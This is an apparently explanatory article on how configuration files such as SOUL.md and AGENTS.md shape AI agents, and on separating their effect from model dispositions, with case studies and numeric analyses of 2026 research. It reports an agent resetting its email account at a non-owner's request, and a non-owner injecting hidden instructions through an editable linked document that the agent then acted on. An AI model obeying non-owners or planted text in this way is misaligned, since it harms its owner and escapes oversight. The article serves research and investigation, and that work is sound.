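# How human-written configuration files shape AI agents, and how to tell their effect from the model's own dispositions

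## What agent configuration files say and what the model brings itself

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, so that its output can send an email, run a command or change a file. Some agents run for weeks without anyone specifying each action. The operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, steers it largely through configuration files. The software loads these text files into the model's context (the text the model receives before it produces any), and they set the agent's role, values or rules, or describe its user. Explaining what such an agent did requires working out how much came from the files and how much the model would have done under almost any instructions.

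OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, is a well-documented case. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, introduced it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He listed a user-defined personality first among the things it did better than ChatGPT.

### One agent and its files

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran an OpenClaw agent called Ash on its own virtual machine, with an email account, a chat server and shell access. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make Ash and several other agents misbehave. Ash used Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights. On every turn, OpenClaw gave the model the contents of a handful of text files. Ash edited those files, so OpenClaw's templates for new agents are a better guide to what each file is for.

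SOUL.md contains the persona, which is the character a configuration file describes through traits, values, manner and relationships. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and continues mostly in short imperatives. The behaviours in this table are guesses based on the wording, since only testing can show whether a given model acts on a given line.

| Line in the default SOUL.md | Behaviour it could produce | What an observer who has not read the file might conclude |
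|---|---|---|
| "Have opinions." | The agent takes sides and contradicts its user on matters of taste | The model has firm views |
| "Be resourceful before asking." | The agent searches files and tries commands before it sends its user a question | The model prefers to act alone |
| "Remember you're a guest." | The agent holds back from repeating private messages | The model has a strong sense of privacy |
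| "This file is yours to evolve." | The agent rewrites its own persona | The model seeks to change itself |

The wording also changes between releases. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contained the rule "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." The current version limits this check to public or outbound actions that nobody requested. An agent that emails a client on request without asking for confirmation follows the current version but arguably breaks the earlier one. Saying that an agent had the default SOUL.md therefore doesn't establish which rule it was given.

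Agents sometimes write their own configuration files. OpenClaw offers users a ready-made prompt to paste into a chat, which has the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md to be blunter and funnier. One line of that prompt, about no longer hedging everything with "it depends", also appears in the SOUL.md of a research agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026).

AGENTS.md holds the working rules. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* has a list of "red lines", including rules to confirm destructive actions that the user did not request and to prefer the recycle bin to permanent deletion. It also has a rule that the agent should stay silent in a group chat if it would only say "yeah" or "nice". A section on initiative lists occasions for contacting the user unprompted, including when there is an important email and when the agent has said nothing for more than eight hours.

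USER.md describes the person the agent serves. OpenClaw's older *USER template* was a questionnaire with fields for name, pronouns and timezone, and prompts such as "What annoys them?" The current default instead calls for directives that start with words like "Always", "Never" or "Prefer". The change matters because the model has to work out how to act on a fact like "Long emails annoy her", whereas "Prefer short emails" is already an instruction.

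IDENTITY.md is a short form with fields for the agent's name, emoji, "vibe" and "creature". OpenClaw's *IDENTITY template* lists "ghost in the machine" as one possible creature and has "pick something you like" beside the name field. An agent that names itself in its first conversation is filling in this form, though the moment can look striking.

HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist for recurring tasks. In the version that Ash ran on, the software started a turn every 30 minutes by default and directed the model to this file. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* contains only comments, so any task in the file came from the operator or the agent. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* no longer lists HEARTBEAT.md as a standard file, and the current AGENTS.md directs the agent to use scheduled automations for recurring checks.

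MEMORY.md holds facts and decisions that should carry over between sessions, and the agent writes most of it. OpenClaw's instructions restrict the file to private sessions with the owner, so an agent may act differently in a group channel because part of its usual context is missing.

### Meta-instructions, tasks and project notes

Much of this text consists of meta-instructions, which are standing instructions about who the agent is, how it should decide or how it should treat its user. A task request such as "Find the March invoice and send it to my accountant" specifies an outcome and no longer applies once the accountant has the invoice. A meta-instruction such as "Be resourceful before asking" isn't tied to an outcome, so it applies to the invoice, next month's flight and a stranger's email that the operator didn't anticipate.

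Notes on a coding project are another kind of content. A line such as "run the tests before each commit" concerns the codebase, and any competent agent working there would need it, whatever its character. An investigator has to classify individual sentences, because files with the same name can hold different kinds of content and a single file can mix them. For Hermes Agent, another framework, Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* assigns identity to SOUL.md and project matters (commands, ports, paths) to AGENTS.md. In OpenClaw, AGENTS.md is the main file of behavioural rules, and its default version contains red lines, a place to record the names of cameras, and a list of things to check two to four times a day.

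The distinction matters because a task request usually makes the reason for the agent's action obvious, as when a user asks it to send an invoice and it does. A meta-instruction's influence is harder to notice because someone other than the current user may have written it, perhaps months earlier, and nobody mentions it when it shapes a decision.

### Text in the context and values in the weights

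All of these files reach the model at run time. OpenClaw's *System prompt* explains that, for each run, the software assembles a prompt from its own fixed sections, adds the workspace files under the heading "Project Context", and sends it all to the model. This doesn't change the model itself. If the operator deletes SOUL.md, its direct influence ends with the first prompt without it, though traces may remain in the memory files and the conversation history.

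Training changes the model itself. A developer adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, and every operator who uses that model gets the same weights. No operator can learn the model's values by reading those numbers.

The two are easy to confuse, partly because they share a name. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, was trying to extract the system message (the hidden instructions at the head of a conversation) from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and got a section labelled "soul_overview". Models often invent such things, so he regenerated the response ten times. The only deviation he found was one dropped parenthesis, which suggested that the model had memorised the text. Willison (2025) reported in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that the recovered text was about 14,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed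 that it was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where the model learns to reproduce example outputs. She said that most of the extractions were fairly faithful, though not always accurate, and that Anthropic meant to release the full version. Anthropic later published a constitution for Claude.

Willison's report dates from 2 December 2025. On 21 December, Steinberger (2025) recorded in the change note to *IDENTITY.md* a rewrite of OpenClaw's templates, including SOUL.md, so that new agents would "boot with spark, not corporate drone energy". The website *SOUL.md*, written in the voice of Steinberger's agent Clawd, makes the link explicit by describing the model as having a soul from training, to which a written file adds "a layer on top". The page is a good source for where the name came from, but the agent that produced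 it had its own soul document, which makes the page a poor source on what an agent is.

One soul document was trained into Claude's weights, and the other is a text file that anyone can edit. Their contents overlap. Claude's document, according to the website, put honesty above sycophancy, and OpenClaw's default SOUL.md contains the words "Not a sycophant." If an OpenClaw agent running on Claude declines to flatter its user, either document could explain the behaviour equally well.

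Training also affects what a model does with the files it receives. A passage Willison quotes from the recovered document says Claude should be "appropriately skeptical about claimed contexts or permissions" when queries arrive through automated pipelines. The same SOUL.md may therefore affect one model strongly and another weakly, so it can be a mistake to treat the file's influence and the model's as separate quantities and add them up.

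### Dispositions and defaults

A model disposition is a tendency that a trained model shows across many different instructions and contexts. If Claude behaved honestly under many different configuration files, tasks and users, that would establish a disposition to honesty, whereas its ability to recite a document about honesty does not.

Default behaviour, a narrower concept, is what a model does in a given situation when the experimenter removes the persona and leaves only the facts of the situation. Training produced that behaviour, and a different developer would have produced a different default, so it is not a neutral state from which the persona departs.

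Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, gave four agents the same files (OpenClaw's defaults plus a shared heartbeat checklist) and the same trigger message, so only the model differed. The agents posted for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The GPT 5.4 agent averaged 96 words per post or comment, and the Claude Opus 4.7 agent averaged 216. Each model had only one agent, so some of that gap may come from the discussions each agent happened to join. Still, there is no reason to pick one model's average over another's as the length an agent writes when nothing influences it.

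Studies often call an agent "default" when it runs on the default files, which can include a persona. Wilson and colleagues, for example, describe their control agent as free of personality-level interventions, but it had OpenClaw's standard persona file, SOUL.md. Deleting that file still leaves OpenClaw's own guidance in the context, including a short warning against power-seeking and an instruction to continue until the work is done or blocked. OpenClaw also adds guidance written specifically for some model families.

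### Why one action settles so little

A little notation makes the problem exact. Write π_M(a | c, h) for the probability that model M takes action a, given configuration c and history h. The letter π stands for "policy", the usual term for a rule that maps situations to actions, and the vertical bar means "given". Here c covers the standing text: the configuration files and the framework's own prompt. The history h covers the conversation so far, the results of tool calls and the message that triggered the turn. Together they make up the effective context, everything the model actually received before it acted. (MEMORY.md straddles the line, since it carries earlier history into c.)

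*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) treats the files and the prompt together as the agent's "configured identity and behavioral policy". That is the right way to list them in a forensic inventory, but they are only text. The policy π_M is what a particular model M does with that text, c, so it is defined only once both M and c are fixed.

In a literal sense, then, every action comes from both the configuration and the model. It is more useful to ask how the action's probability would have changed under another configuration or with another model. Suppose an agent whose SOUL.md contains "Have opinions" objects to its owner's plan. Let c₀ be the same configuration without the persona. The following numbers are invented.

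| | Probability of objecting with the persona (c) | Probability of objecting without it (c₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The persona adds 5 percentage points to something model A mostly does anyway, but with model B it adds 70. Suppose an observer sees one objection and does not know which row applies. The objection had a probability of 0.80 in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.80 = 1, and the observer should be exactly as unsure as before. Watching a hundred more sessions with the same file would give a good estimate of the 0.80 but no information about the second column, which requires a run in which somebody changes c.

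Cases like model A are probably common. *ANIMASK* (2026) compares models playing characters in simulated story worlds with the same models without the persona, at 2,824 decision points per model. The persona called for something other than the model's default at only about a quarter of them. At the rest, even perfectly in-character behavior didn't show whether the persona had any effect. The fraction could be quite different for an email assistant like Ash.

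### Two senses of bias

The word "bias" has two uses in this subject. It can mean that the file changes the agent's judgement, as when a persona or a certain description of the user makes the agent weigh the same facts differently and π_M(a | c, h) shifts. It can also mean that the file misleads an observer into attributing its effects to the model. The first can happen without the second, because a file may strongly affect an agent's judgement even when everyone concerned has read the file and correctly identifies it as the cause.

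An observer could easily mistake a configuration file's effect for the model's own disposition. The research agent in *Is this machine playing?* has a SOUL.md that contains "You are naturally curious" and "You get bored easily". If that agent wanders off to explore, a viewer who sees only the behaviour may report that the model is curious by nature. It might be, but the exploring alone can't show that. In a more ordinary case, an OpenClaw agent writes to its owner one evening, without being asked, after a silent day. The owner may take the message as a sign of attachment or loneliness, but the default AGENTS.md has a rule about eight hours of silence that could explain it.

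## Establish which instructions the agent acted under

To explain an action, an investigator first needs the text the model received. The files in the agent's folder are only a rough guide to that text, because the software may have shortened, skipped or replaced them, and the agent may have rewritten them since. In the notation above, the investigator is trying to recover c and h as they were just before the action.

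### Saving the evidence

The first step is to copy the configuration files, with their modification times and any version history, before anyone sends the agent another message. An agent with write access can change the files on its next turn.

The next step is to capture the assembled prompt, ideally as the complete request sent to the model provider. OpenClaw's `/context detail` command compares each file's size on disk with the size of the injected copy. This quickly reveals truncation, but an investigator still needs the text itself. Even a prompt exported from the framework can be incomplete. When OpenClaw runs on top of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex can add its own memories and instructions after receiving the prompt. If nobody captured the request at the time, the best substitute is to run the same release of the framework on the saved files and capture the prompt it assembles.

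The trigger is whatever started the run, such as a message from the owner, an incoming email or a scheduled job. One run can have several triggers. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* explains that, by default, a message that arrives mid-run joins the run in progress, and the software skips queued tool calls that it hasn't started. If an agent drops a task halfway through, it may have received a new message.

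The agent's memory also needs checking. OpenClaw agents keep daily notes, which normally enter the context only when the agent looks them up. After a bare `/new` or `/reset` command, however, the software can place recent notes at the start of the first turn, so a conversation that looks fresh may already contain them. An agent may also have read other agents' conversations. OpenClaw warns in an upgrade note that agents with session tools can now do this by default where several agents share an installation.

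Tool descriptions can explain behaviour that otherwise looks like temperament. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who did not own Ash gave it a fictional password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset the email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked, so Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail. Somebody who had only Ash's SOUL.md might look there for a line about drastic action, but the missing tool explains much of why Ash reset the account.

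Finally, the record should include any instructions the agent fetched during the run. OpenClaw's prompt lists the available skills (instruction files for particular jobs) by name, description and location, and the model opens the full file when it needs one, so the full text appears among the tool results. Newer versions of the list include a hash, a short code that changes whenever the skill changes, which helps to establish which version the agent read. For instructions on a web page, such as the files Moltbook offers to agents, the record should include the text as well as the address, because the site's owner can change the text later.

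OpenClaw 2.0 introduced incognito conversations, which are not saved in the normal transcript and disappear when the software restarts, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. The model provider still receives every message, so after a restart it may hold the only copy.

### When the prompt differs from the files

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent treat the same SOUL.md differently. The entries for Hermes come from Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md* and the company's guide to its files.

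| State of SOUL.md | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contains text | Goes into the prompt with the other workspace files | Goes first in the prompt and replaces the built-in identity |
| Blank | The software skips it | The built-in identity takes its place |
| Missing | A short "missing file" marker takes its place | The software creates a starter SOUL.md |
| Too long | The software cuts it and inserts a marker | The software cuts it |
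| Edited during a session | On Ash's version, the edit reached the model on the next turn | The edit waits for the next session |

The second and third rows matter when comparing an agent with and without its persona. In OpenClaw, deleting SOUL.md leaves a trace in the prompt, while emptying it does not. In Hermes, either step leaves the agent with a built-in identity text, which begins by telling the model that it is Hermes Agent and should be direct. A blunt reply after someone emptied the file therefore isn't evidence that the model is blunt by default.

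The limit on file length depends on the OpenClaw release. The default in its documentation was 20,000 characters per file in March 2026, 12,000 by May and 20,000 again by July. With default settings, a SOUL.md of 15,000 characters would have reached the model whole in March, truncated in May and whole again in July, even if nobody had edited the file. The limit on all files combined also fell, from 150,000 characters in March to 60,000 in May. Operators can change both limits.

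Truncation can also remove the middle of a file. For project files, Nous Research's *Context Files* describes a method that keeps the beginning and the end, giving the first part 70 per cent of the character limit and the last part 20 per cent. If the limit is 20,000 characters and the file has 26,000, the model receives characters 1 to 14,000 and 22,001 to 26,000, but not the 8,000 in between. Checking that the last line arrived therefore doesn't show that the model received the whole file.

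A rule can also be in the file before the agent acts without having reached the model. Suppose a Hermes session starts at nine, the owner adds a rule to SOUL.md at two, and the agent breaks the rule at three. The file on disk contains the rule, and its timestamp is earlier than the action, but the model was still working from the nine o'clock copy. The same delay applies to facts the agent saves to memory, although it can still use whatever remains in the current conversation. OpenClaw used to inject the files on every turn, as Ash's version did, but its August 2026 documentation describes injecting them on the first turn of a new session.

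An agent can also run under a persona that isn't in SOUL.md. Hermes has a `/personality` command with presets that include a pirate and a noir detective, and it stores the selection in a settings file. In OpenClaw, a hook (custom code that runs at a fixed point) can substitute another persona for SOUL.md while the software assembles the prompt, which leaves the original file on disk unchanged.

### Sub-agents and the 2.0 release

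Agents can hand part of a job to sub-agents, which are separate runs with their own context. According to OpenClaw's July documentation, its sub-agents receive only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, a file of notes on local tools. An owner who writes "Never email a client without asking me" in SOUL.md has therefore instructed only the main agent. Hermes gives sub-agents its built-in identity in place of SOUL.md, so the instruction wouldn't reach them either.

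For sessions in the spring of 2026, the documentation is weak evidence of which files a sub-agent received, and the sub-agent's captured prompt is much better. The March documentation already described the two-file rule, yet the release notes for a May test version (OpenClaw, 2026) list it as a change that keeps persona, identity and user files away from sub-agents. *openclaw context engineering*, an outside guide based on the source code, reports that sub-agents also received SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md and USER.md. Perhaps the documentation described the rule before the code implemented it.

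OpenClaw 2.0, which InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) identifies as version 2026.8.1, changed the files again. The release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), list a change that moved local tool notes into AGENTS.md. TOOLS.md is no longer on the list of standard files. If sub-agents are still limited to AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, they now get only AGENTS.md, but this is an inference.

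Several people can now take part in one OpenClaw session, so the record has to name the sender of each message. The release notes include a fix for an activity view that attributed actions to the wrong participant, which is a good reason to check names against the transcript. OpenClaw now stores transcripts in a database and can make and verify snapshots of it. An investigator who reinstalls an older release to reproduce a fault should take a snapshot first, because sessions created after the upgrade will not appear in the older release.

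### Which instruction prevails

When one file tells the agent to act without asking and another tells it to check first, the software sometimes loads only one of them. Hermes loads only one kind of project file per session, and Nous Research gives the order of priority as .hermes.md, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules. If a developer adds a rule to CLAUDE.md in a folder that also contains AGENTS.md, Hermes won't load that rule.

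When both instructions reach the model, the model developer's published ranking applies. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions and the developer's above a user's. It gives text in web pages and tool results no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, broadly gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users. This order isn't strict, since operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude is meant to treat instructions inside a document or search result as information to weigh.

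Both rankings depend on who is giving the instruction, but a model can usually judge this only from a line's position and wording. OpenClaw normally puts SOUL.md in the system prompt, where an operator's instructions go. Every line in the file therefore has an operator's authority, even if the agent wrote it at a stranger's suggestion.

Coding agents handle configuration files differently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that compliance isn't guaranteed. Under the shared convention for AGENTS.md, the file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence over more distant ones, and an explicit request in the chat overrides them all. These rules don't resolve a conflict between two lines of OpenClaw's Project Context, which contains both SOUL.md and AGENTS.md.

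A ranking describes how a developer intends a model to behave, and only observation can establish whether it does. OpenClaw describes the safety text in its own prompt as advisory and tells operators to use tool permissions, approval steps and sandboxing (confining the agent to an isolated environment) where they need enforcement. An instruction in AGENTS.md depends on the model following it, but a permission setting can block outgoing email whatever the model writes. A good record therefore lists hard limits separately from instructions.

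Ash is an example of the gap. Shapira and colleagues define the owner as the person with authority over an agent, yet Ash reset its email account at someone else's request. Ash also kept asking for detailed instructions after its owner had told it to act autonomously. The researchers were looking for failures and did not try to estimate a rate of compliance. They had also departed from OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. Their findings show that an agent can act on a non-owner's request, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary installation.

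### Who wrote each line

Operators often write very little of SOUL.md, though people tend to credit them with all of it. Comparing the file with the template from the release that created the workspace shows which lines came from the template. The operator is still responsible for leaving those lines in, but they are poor evidence of what the operator wanted.

OpenClaw adds some instructions that never appear in the files, including guidance for particular model families. For GPT-5 models that run through its OpenAI or Codex plugins, this can include an instruction to use a friendlier tone. An owner who finds nothing about warmth in SOUL.md might attribute the agent's warmth to the model when it comes from an OpenClaw setting.

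File names can also mislead. In Hermes, the agent writes USER.md, so the description of the user is the model's summary of what the user told it. Operators can turn on `write_approval` to review entries before the agent saves them. In OpenClaw's first-run conversation, the user and the agent choose the agent's name and personality together. Before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, it also prompts the agent to save important information, so a new line in a memory file may result from a prompt the user never saw.

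When an agent edits its own instructions, it is harder to tell what came from the owner and what came from the model. Suppose an owner writes "Be proactive", the agent chases an unpaid invoice, the owner thanks it, and the agent adds "Owner wants me to chase late payers" to its memory file. The owner supplied the first line and the approval, but the model supplied the generalisation, which another model might have made more narrowly or not at all. The file now contains some of the first model's tendencies. If an experimenter gives it to a second model for comparison, they will attribute those tendencies to the file, even though they came from the first model.

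Shapira and colleagues let their agents change any file in the workspace, including their own operating instructions, and published a visualisation of the edits to the files of one agent, Ash. In one case, a non-owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The constitution was in an online document that the non-owner could edit, and the non-owner later added instructions disguised as holidays, which the agent acted on. A version history of the memory file would not reveal the added instructions, because the link stayed the same.

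The agents were allowed to write plans for themselves into HEARTBEAT.md, but the researchers found that they very rarely did, and most high-level direction came from people. People also caused some of the drift. An early instruction to check email and respond when appropriate led an agent to answer the same messages repeatedly, because it had no instruction about when to stop. The researchers first had the agent devise its own way of tracking replies, and then limited it to unread mail. Someone who saw only the final wording would find the repeated replies baffling and might blame the model.

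Version history can recover much of this. OpenClaw's *docs* recommend keeping the workspace in git, which stores successive versions of files, and the software sets up a git repository for each new workspace if git is installed. The history includes only changes that someone commits (records in git). The agent and its owner may also commit under the same account, in which case matching each change to the transcript can show who made it. For example, a tool call that writes to SOUL.md at 14:02 shows that the agent typed the line, and the messages before it may show who asked for it.

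Write protection is simpler. If the account that runs the agent can read SOUL.md but can't change it, another account must have made any later edit. This protection fails if the agent has administrator rights, as some agents in the study did, because it can then remove the restriction.

### A completed record

The case below is invented. An OpenClaw agent handles email for a small translation bureau. On 14 July 2026 it sent a client a payment reminder without asking the owner, although AGENTS.md contains a rule against doing so.

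| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | 15:12, payment reminder to a client through the email tool |
| Software and model | OpenClaw, July 2026 release, default file limits; Kimi K2.5 |
| Source of the prompt | Full request, saved by a logging program between OpenClaw and the provider |
| SOUL.md | 1,900 characters, complete in the prompt; template text throughout |
| AGENTS.md | 23,400 characters on disk, cut to fit the 20,000 limit. The prompt lacks the line "Ask me before you write to a client", which the owner added in May |
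| USER.md | Blank, so OpenClaw skipped it |
| MEMORY.md | 3,200 characters, complete. Contains "Owner wants me to chase late payers", which the agent wrote on 2 July after the owner thanked it for a reminder |
| Trigger | Scheduled inbox check at 15:00. At 15:10 a message from the owner joined the run: "Get the overdue ones sorted today" |
| Fetched text | A third party's skill file on invoice reminders, opened at 15:11; copy and hash saved |
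| Tools | The agent could send email but had no tool for saving drafts |
| Hard limits | None on outgoing email |
| Sub-agents | None |
| Unknown | Whether the provider added instructions of its own |

The model never received the rule that the owner first thought the agent had ignored, so the episode is no evidence about whether it would have obeyed. The line in MEMORY.md, the owner's message, the skill file and the lack of a drafts tool could each have contributed, and the model might have sent the reminder without any of them. The record isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, but it shows which items to change, one at a time, when someone runs the agent again.

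## Tell the instructions that change behaviour from those that are ignored

An instruction can reach the model and still make no difference, because the agent ignores it or would have done the same thing anyway. Comparing the agent's behaviour before and after somebody edits the file can show whether the instruction has an effect.

### Six edits to Moltbook's instructions

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) makes this comparison for Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, using 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected between 27 January and 9 March 2026. An OpenClaw agent joins by installing a skill with instructions to fetch a checklist, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and work through it. Two other files, skill.md and rules.md, describe what agents can do on the site and what limits apply. When Moltbook edits the checklist,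 every agent that follows it should get the new version at its next check.

The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had 41 copies of these files. The researchers compared successive copies and found six changes. They measured behaviour for seven days before and after each change (only four days after the last). The first change, a limit of 100 comments a day, had no visible effect. These are the main results for the other five.

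| Change in 2026 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February: agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Median time until a post's first comment | 36 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 8 February: caps for an agent's first 24 hours (3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new community) | First-day actions per new agent | 32.91 | 3.96 |
| 14 February: ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
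| 25 February: a maths puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| About 1 March: redesigned checklist | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits and explicit checklist steps ("step 3: do this") change behaviour, while agents ignore general advice ("you should"). Upvoting is one of their main examples. Moltbook's skill.md had encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the checklist had no upvoting step until the redesign, and 97.3 per cent of all comments received no upvotes.

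This is plausible, because the model has to work out when general advice applies and which action would satisfy it, whereas a good checklist step specifies both. But on Moltbook, agents fetched the checklist in heartbeat.md repeatedly, while skill.md was a reference document that may not have been in context when an agent was deciding what to do. Rewriting a line from skill.md as a step in heartbeat.md therefore changes both its wording and how it reaches agents. Separating the two effects would require putting the vague version in the checklist too.

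The redesign was a good test of the claim because the new checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the first priority and told agents to upvote anything they enjoyed. Neither instruction had much effect. The share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent. The researchers suggest that the change in replies needs more time to appear. That seems doubtful for any agent that was following the checklist, since at one check every 30 minutes it would have fetched the new version 192 times in four days.

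They also attribute the 48 per cent fall in posting to the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". That line is more like general advice than a numbered step, so if they are right, agents don't always ignore general advice.

### Other explanations for the drops

The caps on new agents had the largest effect, cutting first-day actions by 88 per cent. Posts per new agent hardly changed, going from 3.78 to 3.57. Other actions, presumably comments, fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4.

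A limit of 20 comments can't easily explain a drop to an average of 0.4, because it makes no difference to an agent that would have written five. At that average, at most 2 per cent of new agents can have reached 20 comments (0.4/20 = 0.02). For the cap alone to have caused the drop, a group of that size would previously have had to write well over a thousand comments each on their first day. Moltbook did have some extremely prolific accounts, but the general slump in commenting at the time is a simpler explanation. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in a single day between 4 and 6 February and fell below 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. The peak fell in the week before the caps and the slump in the week after. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this swing to instruction changes too, though none of their six changes dates from 11 or 12 February.

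The two groups also had no agents in common. Moltbook gained 24,478 new agents in the first week and another 68,629 in the second. The second group may have included more accounts that existed only to post, which could lower the average even if no agent changed its behaviour.

Even if the caps did reduce commenting, that wouldn't show that agents obeyed them. An agent may have tried to post a twenty-first comment and had it rejected by Moltbook's server. The study counts only what appeared on the site, so it can't show whether an agent stopped or was blocked. A log of attempted tool calls could, because it would include rejected requests. The average of 3.57 posts is above the limit of three, so some agents apparently got past the cap, unless the study's "first day" and the platform's 24 hours cover different periods.

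The researchers call the crypto ban a filter, but the change they identify is a sentence added to skill.md. Crypto posts in the main community fell by 83 per cent, but their share of posts there fell by only 4.8 percentage points, from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. These figures imply that other posts there fell by roughly 79 per cent.

| Posts per day in the main community | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
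| Crypto | 24,055 | 4,167 | −83% |
| Everything else (calculated) | about 35,300 | about 7,500 | −79% |

Posts on other subjects, which the ban didn't cover, fell by 79 per cent, almost as much as crypto posts. If crypto posts had fallen by the same percentage, about 5,100 a day would have remained. In fact 4,167 did, so the ban might account for some 900 of the nearly 19,900 crypto posts a day that disappeared. Much of the rest of the fall may be the end of a surge, since posting across the site had reached 148,897 a day on 11 and 12 February, within the "before" week.

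The drop after the redesign has a similar problem. Posting had risen 160 per cent in late February, and after the drop agents still posted about 45 per cent more than in the week before 25 February. The date of the redesign is also approximate, because the archive did not capture the new version until 5 March. Moltbook introduced the puzzles and relaxed its rules on following at the same time, so we can't tell which contributed to the rise.

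Anyone who runs their own agent can avoid most of these problems by testing the old and new versions of a file over the same period, with the same model and saved inputs. It also helps to measure something the edit shouldn't affect, such as the non-crypto posts in this case.

### Instruction-driven and model-driven behaviour

Zerhoudi and colleagues classify behaviour that shifted when the files changed, such as posting volume and spam, as instruction-driven. They classify behaviour that persisted through all six changes as model-driven. Examples include an agreeable tone, similar vocabulary across communities, similar biographies and agents' absence from their own threads.

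The second half of this rule doesn't follow. In the earlier notation, the edits changed only one part of the configuration c. A trait that persists may depend on a part that nobody edited, and each agent had its own files that the 41 snapshots don't cover. If thousands of operators kept OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, their agents would all have received the same persona text throughout the study, which could produce a similar tone whichever model they used. The six edits also weren't aimed at tone, vocabulary or biographies, so there was little reason to expect those to change.

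A clear example of the difficulty is that the post's author never commented in 91.4 per cent of threads with comments. The researchers first attribute this to the checklist, which had no step for checking one's own posts until the redesign. They then list it as model-driven because it persisted. Both explanations could be partly true, but the rule puts each behaviour in only one category. Persistence before the redesign isn't evidence against the checklist explanation, because the step was missing the whole time. The four days after the redesign are weak evidence against it, since the checklist then included the step and authors were still absent from their threads.

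The first half of the rule is safer, but a change in behaviour isn't always a response to an instruction. After agents were told to check the site more often, posts waited longer for their first comment. The researchers attribute this to agents producing so many more posts that commenting couldn't keep up. The edit changed what every agent found in its feed, which is part of the history h, so even an agent that never received the new checklist might have behaved differently.

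The case that a trait comes from the model would be stronger if the trait persisted when the persona itself changed, and if it differed between models with identical files, as post length did in Wilson and colleagues' comparison.

### Compliance in coding agents

Coding agents are easier to study, because a researcher can remove the file and set the same task again. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) did this with four pairings of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The study used 138 tasks from 12 software projects whose developers had written an AGENTS.md or similar file, and 300 tasks from popular projects without one. Each agent attempted the tasks with no file, with a model-generated file and, where one existed, with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests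 for that task.

The files made little difference to how many tasks the agents solved. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 0.5 per cent on one set of tasks and 2 per cent on the other, which could also be chance. They raised costs by 20 and 23 per cent respectively.

The configuration files changed what the agents did without making them noticeably more successful. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap may exist because projects that rely on uv are also the ones that mention it. But agents with a configuration file also used more project-specific tools, ran more tests and read more files, which helps to explain the extra cost.

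Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same in a smaller experiment with 17 tasks and 288 scored runs. Claude Code solved 53.3 per cent of its attempts without the project's AGENTS.md and 55.6 per cent with it. Khatri estimates that the experiment had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, so it could have missed a real effect. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt, compared with 3.67 without it. A count of solved tasks would not show this change. The comparison rests on only four tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory. Claude Code's running time also fell, but Codex showed no similar reduction.

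Neither experiment measures how often agents follow individual instructions in everyday use. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) estimated this rate from public projects. They used a language model to extract 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of configuration files, then generated small programs to check whether the agents' commits complied. Only 2,053 instructions were specific enough to check and applied to at least one commit.

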